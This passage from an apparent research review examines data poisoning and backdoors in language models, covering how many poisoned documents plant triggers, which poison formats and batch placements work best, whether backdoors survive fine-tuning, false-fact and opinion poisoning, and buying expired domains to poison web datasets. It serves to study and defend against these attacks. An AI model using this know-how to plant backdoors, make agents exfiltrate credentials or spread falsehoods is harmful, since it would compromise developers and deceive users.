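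Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, but packing poison into a few batches makes each example less effective. The attack needed more examples when half of each poisoned batch was poison than when only a tenth was. The researchers suggest that the model has to be updated on poison a certain number of separate times, and that a dense batch uses many examples on a single update. An attacker who scatters documents across the web would rarely have this problem, because the documents would end up in different batches.

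The backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, which fits the expectation that a model can be captured before any damage is visible. At first, similar-looking phrases sometimes triggered the backdoor too. After further training on clean text, they mostly stopped working, while the real trigger still often worked. Early poisoning can therefore leave a more precise backdoor that is harder to find.

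Clean training also weakened the response to the real trigger, but slowly. Backdoors that started with almost perfect success rates declined at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

### Earlier studies that counted in percentages

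Before these experiments, researchers usually kept the poisoned share of the data constant. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested three backdoors, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or state false facts, such as that California is larger than Texas.

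All of these attacks except the harmful-request backdoor had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. Some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts when the trigger was present. The researchers lowered the poisoned share for the gibberish backdoor in tenfold steps, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%.

Because every model trained on the same amount of text, this design could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples mattered. But the results agree with those of Souly and colleagues when converted into tokens. A share of 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens, clearly worked, while the next share down, about 100,000 tokens, did not clearly work. In Souly and colleagues' later study, 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough and about 170,000 were not.

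Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a widely used public dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. This is weaker than capture because the attacker makes errors more frequent but doesn't control a particular answer. The attack needs no trigger, though, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

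### Backdoors that make an agent act

A backdoor that makes an AI agent do something harmful on a user's computer seems to require far more poisoned data than one that makes a model produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that carry out tasks by writing terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

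They compared two triggers. The first was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the model's release.

In the main experiments, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, or about 500,000 short documents. The researchers gave each finished agent about 1,000 prompts with a trigger and let it try each prompt 32 times. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one try contained the attacker's command, because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times. The averages over three random seeds were as follows:

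| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two measures can differ widely for the same attack. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in 1.8% of all tries, but 10.5% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt carried the same risk, the second figure would be around 40%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts.

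Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers, although all three sizes trained on the same number of poisoned documents and the same amount of text. Results varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the share of prompts with a success ranged from 24% to 84%.

The design of the poisoned documents mattered even more than model size. The results in the table came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When the documents instead showed conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a fact from the prose, which later training on clean conversations doesn't correct, but learns only a way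 of responding from the conversations, which that training easily overwrites.

The effect almost disappeared at lower doses. Each of these runs used the prose documents and a single seed, and the success rates are again for 32 tries per prompt.

| Trigger | Model size | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
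| Rare string | 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0% |
| File path | 4 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |

The five runs with 250 documents, which covered all three model sizes, produced no successes. The 1.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 documents corresponds to roughly 22 of 32,000 tries. This is evidence that the backdoor had some effect, since the model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but the rate is far too low to count as capture.

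The runs are too noisy to locate a threshold. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did far better than the larger model, and better than models of its own size did on average with ten times as many. This may be because the runs used different seeds and the smaller model was trained on less data.

The number of documents is also a poor basis for comparing this study with that of Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents were about eight times as long. Their 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is closest to the run here with 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens. A similar amount of poisoned text reliably taught models to write gibberish in their study but had almost no effect on an agent's commands in this one. Some of the difference may be because the agents had gone through several further stages of training before the researchers measured success.

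### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers train models further between pretraining and release, so a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive that later training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this property persistence and defines it broadly to include surviving defences, a change of task and further training on clean data.

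Hu and colleagues measured success after each of three training stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Preference tuning, here done by direct preference optimization, trains it to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the share of prompts with a success was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

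Before any of these stages, the share averaged only 30.2%. The model had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests, so it could hardly act on what it had learned from the poisoned examples. A developer who tested the model then would have underestimated the poisoning's effect. Tests of ordinary ability would not have revealed the poisoning at any stage, because poisoned and clean models performed about equally well.

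Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests have often worked less well. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted one in pretraining. After fine-tuning, it had no consistent effect on safety, although the trigger still changed the models' answers and often made them incoherent. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data gave a success rate of over 90%, but clean preference tuning then deactivated the backdoor.

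Souly and colleagues tested a stand-in for safety training on their language-switching backdoors. They trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 examples cut it to almost zero.

A possible explanation for most of these results is that later training removes a backdoor when it trains directly against the behaviour the backdoor produces. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the German questions taught the models not to answer in German. Hu and colleagues' agents learned to write useful commands from their clean training, but nothing in it contradicted what the prose documents had stated about the trigger. If so, developers can easily remove the backdoors they already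 train against, but the ones they haven't thought of are more likely to remain.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that later safety training often failed to remove them, particularly in larger models. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that further training can even strengthen backdoors that came from less than 1% of the fine-tuning data and had almost no visible effect beforehand.

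### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data far more for the same model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They used 1,000 to 100,000 harmless examples and, for each poisoned example, added one harmful request with a refusal. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even though the number of harmless examples varied a hundredfold.

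One model trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger phrase. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but wrong phrase.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make it answer in German after a trigger with a success rate above 80%, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The backdoor for harmful requests took more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

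They also fitted formulas to the results. According to these, a hundredfold increase in the size of the training set raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five for the German backdoor and about three for Llama. They caution that quite different formulas can fit the same data, so these figures are only a rough guide to how little dilution mattered within the range they tested.

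The learning rate mattered more than dilution. With 1,000 training examples, reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The attacker does not normally control this setting.

The position of the poisoned examples in the training data also mattered, and spreading them evenly worked best. When they all came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. Putting them at the very end worked with 100 examples but not with 20, and it didn't work at all when the learning rate declined towards zero during training, as is common. The number of examples needed therefore depends on both the behaviour and the training procedure.

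Other fine-tuning experiments found counts of the same order of magnitude. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reached an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples and a trigger based on input length. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers add to an existing model. The backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples (4.2% of the data) in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones even strengthened the backdoor.

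### A backdoor that took about 1,000 examples

A more complex behaviour needed many more examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B as an agent that writes terminal commands. When the date given to the agent fell in 2026, a backdoor made it send the user's credentials to the attacker while carrying out the requested task.

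The researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181 across 161 training runs. They considered the backdoor installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when they made up almost half of the training set. Successful backdoors became common once there were about 1,000 poisoned examples.

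Near the threshold, the backdoor's success depended heavily on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their seed had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were nearly identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which models had a working backdoor.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. They also sorted the runs by share:

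| Poisoned share of the training set | Runs | Runs in which the backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| Over 65% | 4 | 4 |

Installation becomes more common as the share rises, except for a dip between 35% and 45%. They point to the dip as evidence against an effect of share, but it could easily be due to chance. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 examples, which is better evidence for a minimum number.

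The experiment doesn't show whether such a backdoor would work in a much larger clean dataset, such as 1,000 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. It used at most 3,181 clean examples, so any run with 750 or more poisoned ones had a poisoned share of at least 19%. The researchers also trained for two passes over the data regardless of its size, so larger training sets led to more updates.

The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors went off on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 went off that rarely. The clean examples apparently teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, so an attacker who supplies too many poisoned examples risks exposing the backdoor.

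These numbers are far larger than the two to nine examples that Muhamed and colleagues needed for some of their backdoors. They searched for especially effective combinations of examples, while Pallakonda and colleagues took theirs from a shuffled pool. The behaviours, models and training procedures also differed, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap careful selection would close.

### Measured thresholds

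The table summarizes the main results. Shares refer to tokens for pretraining and to examples for fine-tuning. The success rates for the terminal agents allow 32 tries per prompt.

| Target behaviour | Model | Poisoned items | Share of the training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining* | | | | |
| Gibberish | 600 million parameters | 250 documents | 0.0035% | Worked |
| Gibberish | 13 billion | 250 documents | 0.00016% | Worked |
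| Gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion | 100 documents | 0.0014% to 0.00006% at the standard data sizes | Did not work |
| Gibberish, after post-training | 600 million to 7 billion | About 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Worked |
| Attacker's command, file-path trigger | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| Attacker's command, rare-string trigger | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 10.5% |
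| Attacker's command, rare-string trigger | 4 billion | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Attacker's command, file-path trigger | 4 billion | 250 documents | 0.00005% | 0% |
| *Fine-tuning* | | | | |
| Answering in German | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 examples | 5–9% of 1,000, or 0.05–0.09% of 100,000 | Over 80% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100 examples | 10% | 96% |
| Sending out credentials | Qwen3-4B | Fewer than 750 examples | Up to almost half | Never reached 90% |
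| Sending out credentials | Qwen3-4B | About 1,000 or more | 24% or more | Often 90% or higher |

Across these experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour. Tests on other kinds of data don't establish whether a backdoor there requires a minimum share of poisoned data. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), for example, found no sign of a backdoor in models trained on DNA sequences until about 0.35% of the data they had seen was poisoned. But the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together during each training run, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

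The table contains no frontier model. The largest pretrained model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text, and the largest pretrained agent has 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success rose with model size in their tests. They are extrapolating from three small models, and they name whether the pattern holds for much larger ones as the most important open question.

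No experiment here reproduces all the training a commercial model receives after pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor only during and at the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues included all three common stages, but on a small scale, with 9,369 pairs of answers for preference tuning and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. Many developers also train the model on selected, high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the effect of this stage on backdoors is unknown. The target behaviours are simple, such as changing language or issuing one fixed command. It is still unknown how many examples it would take to make a coding agent write subtle flaws suited to each program it works on.

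## Why does the number of poisoned examples often matter more than their share?

The breakdown point and the predicted capture fraction ε* are both fractions of the data, but the success of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted depended on the number of poisoned examples. A model with a single weight can reproduce both the dependence on share and the dependence on number.

### A model with one trigger feature

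Ridge regression fits a linear formula to data and adds a penalty for large weights. Suppose its only feature, x, is 1 if an example contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The trigger appears in m poisoned examples, all of which the attacker has labelled a, and in no clean example. Training chooses the weight w that minimizes

$$\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + L w^2 ,$$

where L sets the strength of the penalty. For a clean example x is 0, so its term is the same whatever w is. Only $m(a-w)^2 + Lw^2$ depends on w, and it is smallest when $m(a-w) = Lw$, which gives

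$$w = \frac{m\,a}{m+L} .$$

The formula for w does not include the number of clean examples. If L is 50, then 50 poisoned examples bring w to half of a, and 250 bring it to 83% of a, whether the dataset has a thousand clean examples or a billion.

This assumes that the total penalty stays fixed as the data grow. Many developers instead minimize the average loss plus a fixed penalty λw². Multiplying that by the number of examples n turns it into the sum above with L = λn, so the weight becomes

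$$w = \frac{a\,(m/n)}{(m/n)+\lambda} ,$$

which depends only on the poisoned share m/n. With 250 poisoned examples and λ at 0.0005, the two versions agree for a dataset of 100,000 and then separate:

| Examples in the dataset | w as a share of a, total penalty fixed at 50 | w as a share of a, penalty growing with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 83% | 83% |
| 1 million | 83% | 33% |
| 10 million | 83% | 5% |

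The influence formula, which divides the push from the poison by the curvature of the clean loss, is consistent with both columns. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the only curvature in the direction of w comes from the penalty. Averaged over the dataset, this curvature is L/n. If L is fixed, the curvature shrinks as the dataset grows, and the influence of the poison rises in proportion to n. The predicted shift is (m/n)·a divided by L/n, which equals ma/L and doesn't depend on n. The formula implies a constant fraction only if the influence stays constant as the dataset grows, which may not happen when the trigger is absent from clean data.

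A neural network has no single L. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, resembles the growing penalty if training continues long enough for its effect to build up. Stopping training early resembles the fixed penalty. Judging by the measured counts, little in ordinary training seems to counteract a rare trigger over the range researchers have tested. Models with many features can also behave less simply. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses such a ridge model in terms of the poisoned fraction. In that model, a larger fraction can strengthen the response to a weak trigger but reduce the response to a strong one.

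### The contaminated fraction among inputs with the trigger

The 250 documents that captured Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. If no clean document contained the trigger phrase, they also made up 100% of the documents that showed what follows it. Poisoned examples can therefore be a tiny share of the whole dataset but nearly all of the subset relevant to a trigger, and even an estimator with the best possible breakdown point would fail on that subset. Retrieval also produces a small subset when it selects a few passages about the query from a corpus of millions. Training has no such selection step, but an example mostly affects the model's behaviour on inputs that share its features.

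The ridge model can include clean examples that do contain the feature. If there are c of them, all labelled 0, then

$$w = \frac{m\,a}{m+c+L} .$$

Bringing w to half of a now takes c + L poisoned examples, where c is the number of clean examples that contain the trigger. If L is 50, a trigger that never appears in clean data requires 50 poisoned examples, and one that appears in 10,000 clean examples requires 10,050. If the dataset grows tenfold with the same mixture of text, c for the second trigger also grows tenfold, so the attacker again needs a roughly fixed share of the dataset.

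Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a more general result for classifiers with two classes. They assume that the trigger switches on a feature that is always zero in clean data, without disturbing the features that clean data use, and that the learner finds a classifier with no errors on its training set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the backdoor then fails on at most a share r of triggered inputs once the number of poisoned examples reaches the order of

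$$\frac{V+\ln(1/\delta)}{r} .$$

V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the learner's classifiers can produce. The expression does not include the size of the clean set, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small. The attacker may not need to know which features the clean data leave unused. Manoj and Blum show that, for linear classifiers with enough dimensions, a random direction will probably work as a trigger.

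For a large network, V is enormous, so the theorem guarantees success only with far more poisoned examples than have been enough in experiments. It explains why the required number need not depend on the amount of clean data, but it doesn't predict 250.

### Counting updates

Real training takes many small steps towards a solution. Suppose w starts at zero and each poisoned example arrives in a separate batch, moving w by a fraction s of its remaining distance to a. After m such updates,

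$$w = a\left(1-(1-s)^m\right) .$$

If s is 1%, 100 updates on batches with the trigger bring w to 63% of a, and 250 bring it to 92%. Batches without the trigger don't change w, so the number of them in between doesn't matter.

This fits Souly and colleagues' hypothesis that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poison, which would explain why each poisoned example had less effect when a batch contained many of them. Simple gradient descent on the ridge model would not reduce the effect of each example, since ten in one batch make the step about ten times as large. But developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so ten poisoned examples in one batch may move a weight hardly further than one would. This is a plausible explanation for the reduced effect, though Souly and colleagues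 left the question open.

### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

In the one-feature model, clean data have no effect on the backdoor, but *Homeopathic Learning* describes backdoors that hardly form without clean data. Its main experiments use subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that don't visibly show that trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German.

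A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for prompts without a name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German on 72.0% of chat prompts containing the name Michael and on none of the others. Extra training can't explain the change, because the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German answers after as many updates as the mixture had received, and 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

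When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the German rate was 0% when no lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% when all were. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked at 46.0% with 35% poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

There was also a minimum number of poisoned lists. These are the rates at the end of training with 100,000 clean lists, averaged over three runs:

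| Poisoned lists | German answers to prompts with "Michael" |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

Near the minimum, dilution still mattered. With 500 poisoned lists, raising the number of clean ones from 25,000 to 200,000 lowered the highest rates in two runs from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists.

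The minimum also depended on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 stayed at 0%, while two of three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%. The number of separate updates on poison doesn't seem to explain the difference, since by a rough count about 4,800 updates included poison with batches of 16 and about 2,800 with batches of 256. In this experiment, a batch apparently had to contain about one poisoned list on average for the poisoning to work. The signal in each list is probably very weak, so the result may not extend to poison that openly states what the attacker wants.

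### Two explanations for the same poison

The researchers explain the effect with a ridge regression that has two features, one for the task of continuing a list and one for the name. Every poisoned example contains both, so either could account for the German trait. The penalty works like b extra examples that contain the task without the trait and c extra examples that contain the name without it. The researchers assume that b is much smaller than c, because the network represents the task more strongly than a single name. Attributing the trait to the task therefore incurs a smaller penalty than attributing it to the name. A chat prompt doesn't contain that task, so the trait never appears in conversation.

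Clean lists contain the task without the trait, which makes that explanation more expensive. For m poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the name is

$$T = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{m}+\dfrac{c}{b+q\,n_c}} ,$$

where q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned task exactly. With the illustrative values b = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

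| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match q | Trait attributed to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |

As the matching clean data grow without limit, T approaches m/(m + c), which is the one-feature formula with c as the fixed penalty. Once the clean data have ruled out the task as an explanation, only the number of poisoned examples matters.

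Other tests fit this account. Removing the names from all the data reduced the German rate to 0% in each of nine settings, and so did replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data. But under the model, poisoned lists alone should never be enough to teach the backdoor, and Gemma-3-4b-it learned it from 50,000 or more of them without any clean lists. The model also doesn't include batches, so it can't explain the effect of batch size.

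### Birds, reward hacking and digits

The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poison was 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and received an obsolete name from a 19th-century book. These examples alone led Qwen3-8B to answer general questions from Michael in a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 71.9%. The language model used to classify the answers overcounted the persona. A person checked 220 answers that it had classified as showing the persona in a related set of runs, and only 55.5% coherently did.

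Another experiment trained a model on answers that exploit how a task is graded (reward hacking), under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. After training on 970 such examples and no clean data, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, for example harmful, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt.

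The researchers also trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The trained model then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

The models almost always classified patched pictures of 0 to 4, the digits the researchers had poisoned, as 7, with or without the clean data. So the clean pictures mainly determined whether the backdoor spread to new kinds of input. The language experiments also tested the models on prompts unlike their training tasks. This may be why clean data mattered so much in those experiments but made little difference to the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, who tested them on the same kind of input as the poison.

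### Poison without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to mislead everyone can't rely on a rare trigger phrase. Clean examples about the same subject then counteract the poisoned ones, and the ridge model with c clean examples predicts that the poisoned share of examples on that subject will matter.

*Homeopathic Learning* compares the effect of clean data on poisoned examples with and without a trigger. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice made 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instruction examples reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. But when the poisoned examples carried a trigger, 49% to 54% of answers to prompts containing it were misaligned even with the same clean data. The trigger was a system prompt describing the assistant as evil, which may have strengthened the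 effect. A meaningless tag also worked, with rates of 39% to 44%, although those runs used 6,000 poisoned examples.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on a mixture of correct mathematics solutions and solutions that followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov then tested whether a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned a higher probability to the correct or the false solution to the same problem.

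| False solutions in the training data | Problems on which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

In this case, the share of false examples determines which answer the model favours, and the tipping point is near one half. Larger models were no better at recognising the truth. With equal amounts of true and false examples, models with up to 3 billion parameters still assigned about half of the probability to the correct answer.

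Random errors did less damage. When a model with 86 million parameters was trained on four different random errors for every correct solution, it gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies. An attacker can avoid this weaker effect by repeating a single falsehood.

### False facts and the clean text that corrects them

The effect of clean data on false facts depends on what the data is about. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 statements for each of several false capitals, such as Berlin for France. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. Further training on text that left out the affected countries didn't help, and in one set of runs false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the same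 countries restored the preference for the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons.

That recovery could be shallow. Tian and Rizoiu also used a fixed rule to pick a capital from eight cities based only on a model's yes-or-no answers. In one experiment, the rule picked the right city 10.8% of the time for models that had learned false capitals and then the true ones, compared with 88.4% for models that had never learned the false ones.

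A modest amount of poison can change what a model tells everyone about a subject that the rest of the training text doesn't cover. Tian and Rizoiu included 100 passages in a short training run, based on Facebook posts claiming mass arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The resulting models asserted such arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

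More copies of a falsehood bring diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

Local competition doesn't explain everything. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on false statements and found larger shifts for concrete, frequently mentioned facts than for specialized ones. Local competition suggests the opposite, because more clean text supports common facts. However, the clean evidence came earlier in training than the poison, so the two did not compete under equal conditions.

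### Shifted opinions

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. They added short dialogues, without a trigger, that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The company pairs came from the pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues. The doses are reported as shares, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so readers can convert the shares into numbers of poisoned tokens.

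| Model size | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens, approximately | Rise in preference for the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, although their shares differed tenfold. At the same share of 0.01%, the effect on the larger model was nearly twice as large. So the effect of poisoning can also depend on the number of poisoned tokens when there is no trigger. One likely reason is that ordinary web text contains few direct comparisons of these companies, so the attacker's text supplies most of the evidence on that topic. But Graf and colleagues tested the models with dialogues in the same format as the poison, which may have acted as a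 weak trigger. Model size and the amount of data also varied together, so their effects can't be separated.

These shifts fall well short of capture. At the lowest dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's company in 63.7% of tests, up from 52.5% without poison. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the rise shrank from 11.2 points to 2.3.

### Overall loss of quality

The global share should matter most for damage to a model's general ability, because ordinary text contains clean evidence for nearly everything a model predicts, and the poison competes with the whole dataset. Halder and colleagues express this damage as a power of the poisoned share. A narrow falsehood barely affects general ability. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, one of Tian and Rizoiu's models scored 0.31 points lower after learning false capitals than after the same amount of training on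 true ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

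## How easily can an outsider place that much data?

If a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a model at every training-set size tested so far, an attack is about as hard as getting those documents into the training set. Attacking an assistant that searches the web while it answers can take even less, since one page may be enough if the search picks it. Researchers have shown that outsiders can place material in pretraining datasets and, separately, that such material changes models in the laboratory. On live search assistants, though, planted pages have changed the answers that ordinary users get.

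### Expired domains

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download the pictures. Some of the domains (registered website names) in such a list will have expired, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the old address. The buyer can't change the caption, which is part of the list.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. The table shows what $1,000 would buy. The shares are lower bounds, and the last column is calculated from them.

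| Dataset | Year | Images listed | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger buyable share because their domains have had longer to lapse. But an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned examples can buy far more for the same money in a large dataset. New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought 0.1% of it.

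Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset to find out whether people still download these lists. They logged the requests but served no images, and in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To test the effect on a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose images that had suitable captions and were hosted on domains that cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

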